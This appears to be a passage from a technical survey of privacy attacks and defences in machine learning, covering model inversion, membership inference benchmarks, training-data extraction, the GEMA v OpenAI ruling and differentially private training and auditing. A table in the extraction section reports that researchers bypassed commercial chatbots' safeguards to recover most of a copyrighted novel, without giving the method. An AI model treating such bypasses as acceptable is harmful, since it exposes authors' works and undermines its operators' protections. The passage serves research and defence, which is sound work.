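where T is the model under attack, c is the chosen person's class and L is the loss for that class. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient through both models and changes z, so the result always looks like a face. The Plug-and-Play Attack of 2022, a standard test of this kind, needs white-box access to T.

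A reconstructed face may look realistic but show the wrong person. Researchers usually check this with a separate classifier trained to recognise the same people. The reconstruction rate is the share of attempts in which this classifier's top prediction is the intended person.

### A typical face or an actual photograph

A successful reconstruction shows what the members of a class have in common. If the class is one person, the reconstruction is a recognisable face. If the class is "cat", it is a generic cat, and if the class is "high risk of complications", the reconstruction may not resemble any particular patient. None of these is necessarily a picture or record from the training set.

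In one experiment from *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every training photograph before training a face classifier. The standard attack still reconstructed 59% of the people, compared with 63% for a classifier of similar accuracy trained on whole photographs. The attack can't have copied the deleted pixels, because the classifier was never trained on them. The classifier learned roughly what each person looks like from the remaining pixels, and the generative model supplied the rest.

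In the other experiment, Torp and colleagues shuffled the labels, so each class contained unrelated faces. The network memorised 99.6% of the shuffled labels, but the reconstructions were much further from the training photographs than usual. They conclude that memorisation doesn't explain exposure to this attack. The experiment supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that memorisation is harmless. The shuffled network got only 0.1% of test pictures right, so someone who knew the shuffled labels could identify nearly every member by checking whether the network's answer for each picture matched its label. Membership inference therefore has to be tested separately, even when the reconstruction rate is low.

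### Robust models and membership

Several studies suggest that making a model more robust can make it less private. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six defences on up to three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, they used equal numbers of images from inside and outside the training set. A confidence threshold correctly classified 57.4% of these images for an ordinary network and 74.9% for a network of the same design trained with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. Attacking each image first and then checking the network's confidence raised the second figure to 75.7%.

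The guesser's advantage rose from 0.15 to 0.51. Most of this advantage comes from overfitting. Under attack, the robust network classified 96.1% of its training pictures correctly but only 46.6% of test pictures, and this gap alone gives an advantage of 0.49. Song and colleagues also argue that adversarial training makes the model's answers stable mainly around the training pictures, so each training picture influences the model more.

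This is fairly good evidence that the training method caused the leak, since the network design and data stayed the same, but weaker evidence that robustness itself causes leaks. The later network by Amini and colleagues was much more robust, yet its gap under attack was less than half as wide, so a robust model trained on more data may expose its members less. The study also measured average accuracy, which can be misleading.

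### Defences against reconstruction

The two papers on reconstruction examine how defences against it affect robustness. Torp and colleagues studied three defences meant to limit how much a network retains about its training pictures. Across 18 networks, with and without these defences, a formula based on clean accuracy and robust accuracy accounted for about 95% of the variation in reconstruction rates. In one set of networks, the undefended one had a reconstruction rate of 88% and kept 90% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.0005. With a defence called TL-DMI, the reconstruction rate was 19% and accuracy at the same budget was 0%.

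The researchers used these small budgets, 0.0025 and below on a scale from 0 to 1, because every network had 0% robust accuracy at the usual 8/255. Even the largest is less than one colour step, so an attacker who submits ordinary image files couldn't make such changes. The robustness that the defences gave up was therefore already of little practical use. The result is more interesting for the cause it suggests, which is that an attacker who follows a network's gradients learns little about what a face looks like if the network relies on the predictive features that people don't notice.

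To test this, Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training. For each photograph, they computed a small perturbation towards another person's label and trained the network to give the perturbed copy that wrong label, alongside ordinary training on the original. They trained ten networks and chose at random which five would get this treatment. The reconstruction rate fell from 84% to 6.5%. The random assignment shows that the treatment caused the drop, but it doesn't prove that the change in features was the reason, because the treatment might also have made the gradients harder for the attack to follow.

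The same group examined that possibility for other defences in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026). They changed the loss in the Plug-and-Play Attack and raised its learning rate tenfold. The middle columns of the table show the reconstruction rates for one network design and one collection of faces. The last column shows the results of rescoring the standard attack's pictures with a classifier that was itself adversarially trained.

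| Network | Standard attack | Best of three attacks | Standard attack, robust classifier as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 96.9% | 46.3% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 13.1% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 23.2% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 6.9% |
| Adversarial training (larger budget) | 43.0% | 63.2% | 90.1% |
| Reversed adversarial training | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.2% |

On the networks where changing the attack had an effect, rates on these faces rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. The baseline was the team's own runs of the standard attack, not the figures published by each defence's designers. NegLS had mostly obstructed the attack's search, much as gradient masking does with adversarial examples. Reversed adversarial training held up, which supports the explanation based on features, although the team tried only simple changes to the attack.

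With the stronger attacks and the robust judge, the formula also predicted reconstruction rates for defences and training methods that the team hadn't used to fit it. It accounted for about 74% of the variation, with a typical error of 16 percentage points. The result is a correlation. Both papers come from one laboratory and study white-box attacks on face classifiers.

The adversarially trained network is the hardest case to fit to a general law. Under the standard attack, it leaked about half as much as the undefended network when scored by the usual judge, but about twice as much when scored by the robust judge. Smith and colleagues treat neither judge as definitive. The experiments therefore give good evidence that making a network rely on less visible features can prevent reconstruction, but leave open whether making a network more robust exposes more faces. Asking people to match the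 reconstructions to photographs would help settle this question, since the harm depends on whether a person can recognise the face.

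## Membership tests and text extraction on language models

Attacks on face classifiers usually recover only a likeness, but a language model can sometimes repeat a training passage word for word. Even so, the usual membership inference tests do little better than guessing on most of the text in a language model's training data.

### Scoring a passage

A language model reads the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on a passage is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose the five tokens of a phrase get probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.02, 0.6 and 0.3. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.11, 3.91, 0.51 and 1.20, so the loss is 1.29. Most membership tests for text start from these numbers:

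- **Loss.** The tester applies a single loss threshold, as with pictures. Clichés and legal boilerplate have a low loss whether or not the model trained on that copy of them.
- **Loss relative to another model.** If a second model has a loss of 1.60 on the same phrase, the target's lead of 0.31 is better evidence than the 1.29 alone. A cheaper version, called Zlib, replaces the second model with an ordinary file-compression program and compares the loss with the compressed size of the text.
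- **The least likely tokens.** Min-K% averages only the most surprising part of the passage. With a share of 40%, it uses the tokens at 0.02 and 0.3 and gives 2.56. New text usually contains a few words that the model hardly expected, and training on the text should make those words less surprising.
- **Loss after other text.** ReCaLL measures how the loss changes when the tester puts passages known to be non-members in front.

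Tao and Shokri also apply their InfoRMIA score to language models token by token, so a tester can see which words carry the evidence.

All these tests have only a weak signal to detect. Image classifiers usually train on the same pictures many times, but language models often train on an enormous corpus only once. A typical passage therefore affects one small update to the parameters, and later updates can partly undo the effect. The distinction between members and non-members is also unclear. A news agency's story may appear on fifty websites, and leaving one copy out of the training set doesn't make its sentences new to the model.

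Papers on language models mostly report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen non-member. If three members score 9, 6 and 4, and three non-members score 7, 5 and 3, the member scores higher in six of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

In 2024, Duan and colleagues ran the existing tests on members and non-members from the same sources. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (Baidoo and Diboo, 2026) reports an AUC of about 0.5 for that study. Other papers from the same period reported values around 0.8.

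### Test sets that give the answer away

Much of the difference came from how researchers chose their non-members. A tester who doesn't know exactly what a model was trained on can use text written after the training data ended, since the model can't have seen it. But newer text differs from older text in many ways unrelated to the model.

Suppose a tester takes 1,000 encyclopedia entries from 2016 as members and 1,000 from 2025 as non-members. If 60% of the older entries mention 2015 or 2016 and only 3% of the newer ones do, then labelling every entry that mentions either year as a member identifies 60% of the members at a false-positive rate of 3%. This rule never queries a model, so its results would be the same for a model trained on none of the entries. The difference in dates also inflates the results of loss tests. A model whose training data ended in 2024 has a high loss on the names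 and events of 2025, and it would have a fairly low loss on a 2016 entry even if its developers had left that entry out of the training data.

WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, had this flaw. Its members were Wikipedia articles from before 2017, and its non-members were articles from 2023 onwards. Das and colleagues used the benchmark to train a classifier that only counted words. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this classifier found 94.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%, far more than the best attack proposed on the benchmark.

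Filtering can cause a similar problem. Duan and colleagues' benchmark, MIMIR, has versions that discard non-members sharing too many word sequences with the training set. This removes near-copies, but the remaining non-members are unusually different from the training set. Meeus and colleagues found that a word-counting classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some of these versions.

CheckMIABench avoids both problems by using the order of training. The developers of Pythia, a family of open models, shuffled their training text, published the order and saved copies of each model during training. Wang and colleagues took the copy saved at step 97,000, just before the end of the first pass through the data. Text used before that step counts as a member, and text scheduled for later counts as a non-member. Because the text was shuffled, the two groups should not differ in any other way. Four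 kinds of classifier that saw only the text got AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, which confirms that the split gives no obvious clues.

The researchers then ran six published tests on five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. All 30 AUCs fell between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly above 0.5. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best test found 2.5% of members on the smallest model, but only 0.6% on the largest.

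The same tests look far better on WikiMIA-25, a newer benchmark that separates members from non-members by date (Yi and Li, 2026, *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*).

| Test | AUC, split by date (Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters) | AUC, matched split (Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.730 | 0.506 |
| Zlib | 0.722 | 0.499 |
| Min-K% | 0.773 | 0.489 |
| ReCaLL | 0.961 | 0.498 |

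The columns also differ in model size and kind of text. Old Wikipedia articles may have appeared in the training data several times, so the scores in the first column could partly reflect real detection of membership. But a fall from 0.961 to chance is hard to explain without the dates.

Yi and Li built WikiMIA-25 to evaluate SimMIA, a membership test for commercial models that return only text. For each word in a passage, SimMIA gives the model everything before that word, samples the next word several times, and measures how close the samples are in meaning to the real word. It then repeats this with seven non-member passages placed before the text, as in ReCaLL. With ten samples per word, a 32-word passage needs about 620 answers from the model. SimMIA's AUC was 0.867 on Claude 4.5 Haiku, 0.754 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.757 on GPT-5. A version that counted only exact matches reached 0.902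 on GPT-5.

These figures don't show that anyone can identify the training data of a commercial model. The members date from 2015 and 2016 and the non-members from 2025, so a test could separate them by date alone. The passages placed in front are also non-members, and they may make other text from 2025 easier to predict because it comes from the same period. A tester using SimMIA should first run a word-counting classifier on the same passages, because only the part of the score that the classifier can't match is evidence about the model.

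### A stronger test on larger models

CheckMIABench leaves open whether the tests are too weak or the models retain too little. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, addressed this by running LiRA, which compares the target with reference models trained with and without each record. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web pages from C4, a public collection. In the largest case, they trained the reference models on over 20 billion tokens. Each text had an even chance of being in any given training set, so its date gave no clue to whether it was included.

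In the main experiment, each model trained for one pass on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. The attack used 128 reference models. In a separate trial, doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

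LiRA clearly beats guessing, so models retain some information about text they have seen only once. But its AUC never reaches 0.7, even when the attacker can train 128 copies of the target, and only a few companies could do that for a leading model. Tests that use less compute are unlikely to do better in the same conditions. The results show no steady trend with model size. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly equal results across sizes, since the data grew in proportion to the model, and they suspect that small differences between training runs had a large effect. When they held the data at 8.3 million texts, LiRA identified more of the training texts in larger models.

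Repeating the training data made a clearer difference. A model with 44 million parameters gave an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its data. The same design gave 0.744 after two passes through half the data, with the same total number of tokens. With the 140-million-parameter model, ten passes raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. Passages were also easier to identify if they were longer or appeared late in training. The effect of timing matters for CheckMIABench because it draws its members evenly from training up to step 97,000, so most of them appeared long before the test.

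The attack was least reliable on individual texts. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training set, 287 were not in it. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, LiRA's most confident predictions were almost never wrong. The prediction for a particular text could also change with the order of the model's training data.

AUC, like average accuracy, hides this weakness. In Hayes and colleagues' experiments with repeated passes, AUC rose while the share of members found at very low false-positive rates sometimes fell.

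Baidoo and Diboo therefore want papers to report results at false-positive rates of 1% or less, compare them with guessing, and draw members and non-members from the same period. This is good advice, but their proposed replacement for AUC is less useful. It combines five signals into one membership score per text, then averages the scores over members and non-members together. With equal numbers of each, an attack that scored every member 1 and every non-member 0 would average 0.5, the same as an attack that scored every text 0.5. The weights are also fitted to the test set, so the score could come to rely on a date cue as well. Baidoo and Diboo say that Hayes and colleagues split their texts after training, but Hayes and colleagues split them at random before training.

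### When a model repeats its training text

A membership test uses the model's probabilities to judge whether a passage the tester already has was in the training data, while extraction gets the model to write the passage out. Hayes and colleagues found no link between success at one and success at the other, though researchers had often treated one as a sign of the other. None of the 713 training passages that the membership test LiRA correctly placed in its top 1,000 was practical to extract. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

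Some passages are much easier to identify as training data because the model reproduces them at length. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, an influential early study by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues in 2021, required a match long enough that memorisation was by far the most plausible explanation. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from an early version of ChatGPT, although its training data was secret. They counted only passages of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words, that exactly matched text in a large collection likely to resemble the training data.

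For models with public parameters, researchers usually take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated the probability of that continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 90% would produce all 50 only 0.5% of the time. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability of the full continuation was at least 0.1%, which requires a typical probability of about 87% per token.

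They applied this to 200 books and 14 models, starting a new passage every ten characters. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 overlapping passages. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised some books almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. An average over all books would have hidden this and would be of little use to an author who wants to know about one book.

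Commercial chatbots are harder to test because they hide their probabilities and have safeguards against reciting protected text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. Their software finds runs of words that match the book, joins runs separated by only a few differing words, and discards any joined run with fewer than 100 matching words. The score is the number of remaining matching words divided by the number of words in the book. If 60,000 words of an 80,000-word novel remain, the score is 75%. This method excludes short coincidental matches, but it also misses some genuine copying, such as passages in the wrong order.

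| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter novel recovered | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The figures come from the most successful run on each model, with different settings, so they can't be used to rank the models by risk. They are also higher than the results for a typical book. Ahmed and colleagues tried thirteen books, and most experiments recovered 10% or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of four books, two of them still in copyright. Companies have since replaced all four models. The experiment still showed that safeguards on a commercial product didn't reliably prevent the extraction of whole chapters.

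Nobody fully understands why a model memorises one text and not another. Repetition is probably part of the reason, because a famous novel appears online in many copies and quotations. That would also explain why membership tests can do badly on average while extraction succeeds on a few well-known works.

### What each result can prove

An author who believes a company trained a model on her novel might run a membership test and get a high score. To persuade a court, she would have to show how rarely the test gives such a score to a novel that wasn't in the training set. That requires comparable novels known to have been left out, and usually only the company knows which those are. If she uses novels published after the training data ended, differences in date could explain the difference in scores. She also can't train hundreds of copies of the model without her book to see how they score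 it. A high score may justify asking the company to disclose its data, but it's weak proof by itself.

She would have a stronger test if, before publishing, she had generated 1,000 random strings of digits, chosen one by lottery, put it on her website with the text, and kept the other 999 private. If the model had not been trained on the published string, the chance that its loss would be lower on that string than on all the others would be 1 in 1,000. The strings don't differ in date or topic, so the false-positive rate is known without access to the training data. However, the method requires access to the model's probabilities. It also can't help with a book published years ago, and the company's filters might remove the string before training.

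Extraction is stronger evidence than a membership test. A model that had never seen a passage would produce 100 correct words in a row about once in 10³⁰ attempts, even if it gave each correct word a probability of 0.5, which is high for a novel. A long match therefore shows that the passage was in the training data and that the model retains it, provided that the tester didn't supply the text and the chatbot couldn't look it up. It doesn't show where the company got the passage, since a page of a famous novel might come from a pirated copy or from a fan's website. Ahmed and colleagues limit their claims to the passages they recovered. Failure to extract a text proves very little, because another method might succeed.

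Cooper and colleagues note that a court may not care much about a passage that takes thousands of attempts to reproduce, even though reproducing it proves memorisation in the scientific sense. They also think their results help both sides in American copyright cases. Companies can't truthfully say that models hold only general statistics, but authors will find it harder to sue as a group when a model has memorised one member's book and not another's. If a court decided that the model itself was an infringing copy, it could order the company to destroy the model. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the first two American rulings held that training can be fair use, with limitations, and the judges in both cases noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their works.

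### GEMA v OpenAI

A German court went further after GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright. According to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court's main finding was that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI had argued that users are responsible for what the chatbot writes, but SpaceDaily reports that the court found the plaintiffs entitled to compensation for the copies in the outputs as well as in the models.

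OpenAI also relied on an exception that allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that the court rejected this because a memorised lyric remains in the finished model without serving any further analysis. Under this reasoning, extraction can be used in court to show that the model contains a copy, as well as to show what a company trained on.

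The ruling isn't final. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and the appeal was still under way on 31 July 2026, according to a news report of that date, *KI-Urteil* (2026). The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the decision covers only the nine lyrics, and that a Hungarian case before the EU's Court of Justice, C-250/25, could clarify the questions of interpretation.

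The Munich court has ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, a company whose model generates music, in another decision that isn't yet final. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which stores a picture or song imperfectly but is still a copy. This contradicts a British ruling in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI, so the same evidence of memorisation could lead to different results in London and Munich.

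## Training with differential privacy

Membership inference and text extraction work only if a single record has a detectable effect on the finished model. Differential privacy guarantees a limit on this effect for every record, whatever attack someone later tries. It is a property of the training procedure, so a developer can't add it to a model after training.

### The guarantee

Training involves chance, for example in the choice of records for each batch, so a hospital that trained its risk model twice would get two slightly different models. Suppose it trained many models with the ninety-year-old patient's record and many without it. Under differential privacy, any given result would be about equally likely in both groups. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use this definition:

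Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε_DP · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the training procedure, D and D′ are any two training sets that differ by one record, and S is any set of possible finished models. The privacy budget ε_DP limits how much the probability of producing a model in S can differ between D and D′. Apart from the added term δ, one probability can be at most e^ε_DP times the other. If ε_DP is 1, that factor is e, or about 2.72. If 1% of the models trained without a patient's record had some property, at most 2.72% plus δ of those trained with it could have that property.

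The term δ allows for rare failures of the guarantee and must be much smaller than 1 divided by the number of records. A procedure that published one random record out of 50,000 would satisfy the definition with ε_DP = 0 and δ = 1/50,000, although it would expose somebody every time.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows or controls all the other records, and no later calculation on the model can weaken it. But differential privacy doesn't hide patterns in the population, so attribute inference based on those patterns still works.

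### One step of private training

A developer could train a model as usual and add noise to the finished parameters. But nobody can calculate closely how much one record affects those parameters, so a safe amount of noise would ruin the model. Abadi and colleagues add noise during training instead. Their method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random batch, giving every record the same small chance of inclusion.
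2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If its ℓ2 norm is above a limit C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ × C to every component of the sum.
6. Divide by the expected batch size and move the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.
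7. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

Suppose a model has two parameters, C is 1, and a batch of three records gives the gradients (3, 4), (0.3, −0.4) and (0, −2). Their lengths are 5, 0.5 and 2. Clipping turns the first into (0.6, 0.8) and the third into (0, −1), and leaves the second unchanged. The sum is (0.9, −0.6), and removing any one record would move it by at most 1. With σ = 1, the noise might be (−0.7, 0.2), which makes the sum (0.2, −0.4) and hides most of the signal. With 3,000 similar records, the sum would be a thousand times as long but the noise would be no larger, so private training works best with very large batches.

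The ε_DP that can be proven for a whole run depends partly on how the developer adds up the privacy loss from each step. Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant, which tracks the probability distribution of the privacy loss instead of a single worst-case figure for each step. For 10,000 steps with 1% of the data in each batch, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, the best earlier theorem gave ε_DP = 9.34, and the moments accountant gave 1.26. The training and the noise are identical in both cases, but the proven factor drops from more than 11,000 to 3.5. With the moments accountant, training for four times as long only about doubles ε_DP, to 2.55.

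### The limit on membership inference

The definition leads directly to a limit on every membership test. Let S be the set of finished models for which the attacker would answer "member". The probability of landing in S when the record was in the training set is the true-positive rate, and the probability when it wasn't is the false-positive rate. Therefore:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε_DP × false-positive rate + δ

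| ε_DP | Factor | Highest true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% (ignoring δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.16% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit |

In the last row, the formula gives a limit of 298%, which is above 100% and so rules nothing out. Applying the definition to the answer "non-member" lowers the limit to 99.97%, which is still too high to be useful.

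These rates apply to each record separately, over many repetitions of the training, so the guarantee protects the most unusual patient as well as the average one. Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the ninety-year-old was in the hospital's data. If ε_DP is 1, no test can raise that chance above about 2.7%. If ε_DP is 8, the limit is about 97%.

### The cost in accuracy and computing

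Clipping and noise both distort the gradients, so private models are usually less accurate. On CIFAR-10, Abadi and colleagues' network scored about 80% without privacy and 73% with ε_DP = 8, even though they trained its early layers on other images that they treated as public. Later teams improved the method. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) reports 78% at the same ε_DP. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) reports above 85%, but only with values of ε_DP so large that the guarantee is meaningless.

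| ε_DP | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | Abadi and colleagues |
| 4 | 70% | Abadi and colleagues |
| 8 | 73% | Abadi and colleagues |
| 8 | 78% | Steinke and colleagues |
| More than 3,000 | 88% | Aerni and colleagues |
| More than 100 million | 91% | Aerni and colleagues |

Private training also takes more computation. Ordinary training software computes one gradient for a whole batch, but clipping requires a separate gradient for every record. Computing these gradients is the slowest part of DP-SGD, according to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide. For language models, the noise also makes training less stable and requires much larger batches, according to Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement.

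VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy when Google released it in 2025. Its privacy budget is ε_DP ≤ 2, with δ of about 1 in 9 billion. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), describes training on 2,048 chips for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch. This totals about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes through the training text. The report compares the model with Gemma 3, a non-private Google model of the same size, and GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

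| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google says private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 design and training recipe. The gap is also narrower on some tasks. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) scored generated texts by the share of their factual claims that were correct. On AI topics, VaultGemma averaged 43.2%, Gemma 3 51.9% and GPT-2 27.7%. On science, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, about the same as GPT-2's 39.1%.

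No larger language model trained privately from scratch seems to have appeared since. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, reports that the company has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters, but the only private pretraining it mentions is VaultGemma's. Private fine-tuning protects only the records used at that stage. If the model memorised someone's address from a web page during pretraining, an attacker could still extract it.

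### What counts as one record

The guarantee covers the addition or removal of one record, but one person may have many records. If a patient had five hospital stays and each is a separate record, an ε_DP of 1 per record guarantees only an ε_DP of 5 for her. The factor exp(ε_DP) rises from 2.7 to 148, and δ grows too. The hospital can avoid this by treating all of a patient's stays as one record and clipping their combined gradient, or by limiting how many stays each patient contributes. A reported ε_DP is incomplete without a definition of what counts as one record.

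For VaultGemma, one record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google packed documents into these sequences, so a long document may be spread over several. The sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. With seven copies, a budget of 2 becomes 14, and the factor is 1.2 million. The guarantee is therefore weakest for text that appears often, which is also the text that language models are most likely to memorise.

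Google detected no memorisation when it ran the usual 50-token extraction test on about a million training passages, even counting near-matches that differed by up to 10%. Every non-private Gemma model had reproduced some passages in this test. This suggests that the actual protection for repeated text is better than the worst case, although the test would probably not detect a passage that the model produces only once in a thousand attempts.

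### Auditing with planted records

A proof gives an upper limit on ε_DP, and an attack gives a lower limit. If a membership test has a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% on some record, ε_DP must be at least ln(5 / 0.1) = 3.9, ignoring δ and sampling error. If the developer claimed a budget of 1, there must be a mistake in the proof or the software.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, used this to test a published method whose developers claimed 98.9% accuracy on MNIST with ε_DP = 0.21, a budget 30 times smaller than the previous best. They mislabelled a test digit and drew a small checkerboard in its corner, then trained 100,000 models with this planted record and 100,000 without it. The loss on the digit fell below a chosen threshold in 4,922 of the first group and 174 of the second. Even allowing for sampling error, these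 counts implied an ε_DP above 2.79. The method's code had divided by the batch size once too often when setting the noise, which made the noise thousands of times too small. The developers accepted the finding. Training a thousand models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics card, would have been enough to refute the claim.

Training even a thousand copies is out of the question for a large model. Steinke and colleagues showed how to audit with a single training run:

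1. Prepare many planted records, such as pictures with wrong labels.
2. Flip a coin for each to decide whether to include it.
3. Train the model once.
4. Score every planted record, for example by how far training reduced its loss.
5. Guess "included" for the highest scores and "left out" for the lowest, and make no guess about the rest.
6. Count the correct guesses.

If δ is negligible, each guess can be right with a probability of at most e^ε_DP / (e^ε_DP + 1), which is 73% for a budget of 1. At most about 731 of 1,000 guesses should then be right on average, and more than 770 would refute the claimed budget with 95% confidence. If 900 were right, ε_DP would have to be at least about 1.8. Because the coin flips are independent, planting a thousand records in one run is nearly as informative as doing a thousand runs with one record each.

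Steinke and colleagues audited CIFAR-10 models with proven privacy budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8, using 5,000 planted records and access to every training step. They measured lower limits of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 on the true budgets. The planted records reduced accuracy by 2 points at the largest budget. A low result from this audit doesn't prove that the true budget is low. In an idealised case with an exact budget of 4.38, the method could show only that it was at least 2.68. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) points out that the strongest membership tests, such as LiRA, don't suit an audit based on a single training run because they need reference models.

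Someone who receives a finished model can't plant records in its training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes comparing known members with known non-members and correcting for other differences between the two groups. It likens this to an observational study, and planting records at random to a clinical trial. The audit can therefore be no more reliable than the correction, and differences in date alone have already produced misleading results in many tests on language models.

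Audits have found several kinds of bug, but any one audit can miss some. One common error is to clip the average gradient instead of each record's own. With this error, removing the first record in the three-record example would move the result by about 1.5 instead of at most 0.33. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) tests for this error and for noise of the wrong size, but says its audit would probably miss a bias in how the software picks records for each batch. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) detected an error in a published variant of DP-SGD at every setting tried, while an earlier audit detected it only where the claimed budget was small.

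Examining the program directly is often easier. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) run the software on a dataset, then run it again with one record changed and the same random noise. If an internal value that should not depend on the data differs between the runs, there is a leak. They also check whether the record's effect is larger than the software assumed when it set the noise. They found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries, so even developers who use a well-known library should run such a check.

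### Informal defences and very large budgets

Training with differential privacy reduces accuracy, which has led many researchers to propose privacy defences without a guarantee. Aerni and colleagues argue that three faults in the evaluations made these defences look better than they are: the tests averaged over all records, the attacks were weak or ignored the defence, and the differentially private models used for comparison were badly tuned.

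Average results can hide a serious risk to individual records. Suppose a "defence" reveals whether one person is in the training set and nothing about anyone else. On a dataset of 50,000 records, a membership test finds almost nobody, so the defence passes. Aerni and colleagues, who give this example, found a milder form of the same problem in real models. They measured the risk to each picture in CIFAR-10 using 20,000 models trained on random halves of the dataset. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the LiRA attack found about 4% of members overall, but it found the most exposed picture 99.9% of the time. Measuring this normally takes thousands of models, so they recommend planting 500 records that resemble the most exposed ones and training 64 models.

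They then tested five defences on CIFAR-10, choosing the attack and the planted records to suit each one. At the same false-positive rate:

- HAMP scrambles the model's confidence scores, which held LiRA to 2.1% of ordinary members. An attack using only the predicted labels found almost three times as many.
- Data-free distillation trains the final model only on synthetic pictures. It looked like one of the safest defences on average, but the attack found 72% of planted pictures with wrong labels.
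- SELENA trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then teaches a final model each picture using only models that had not seen it. A wrong label can still leak through a near-duplicate. The attack found 53% of mislabelled pictures when half of them had a duplicate in the training set, and 14% when none did.
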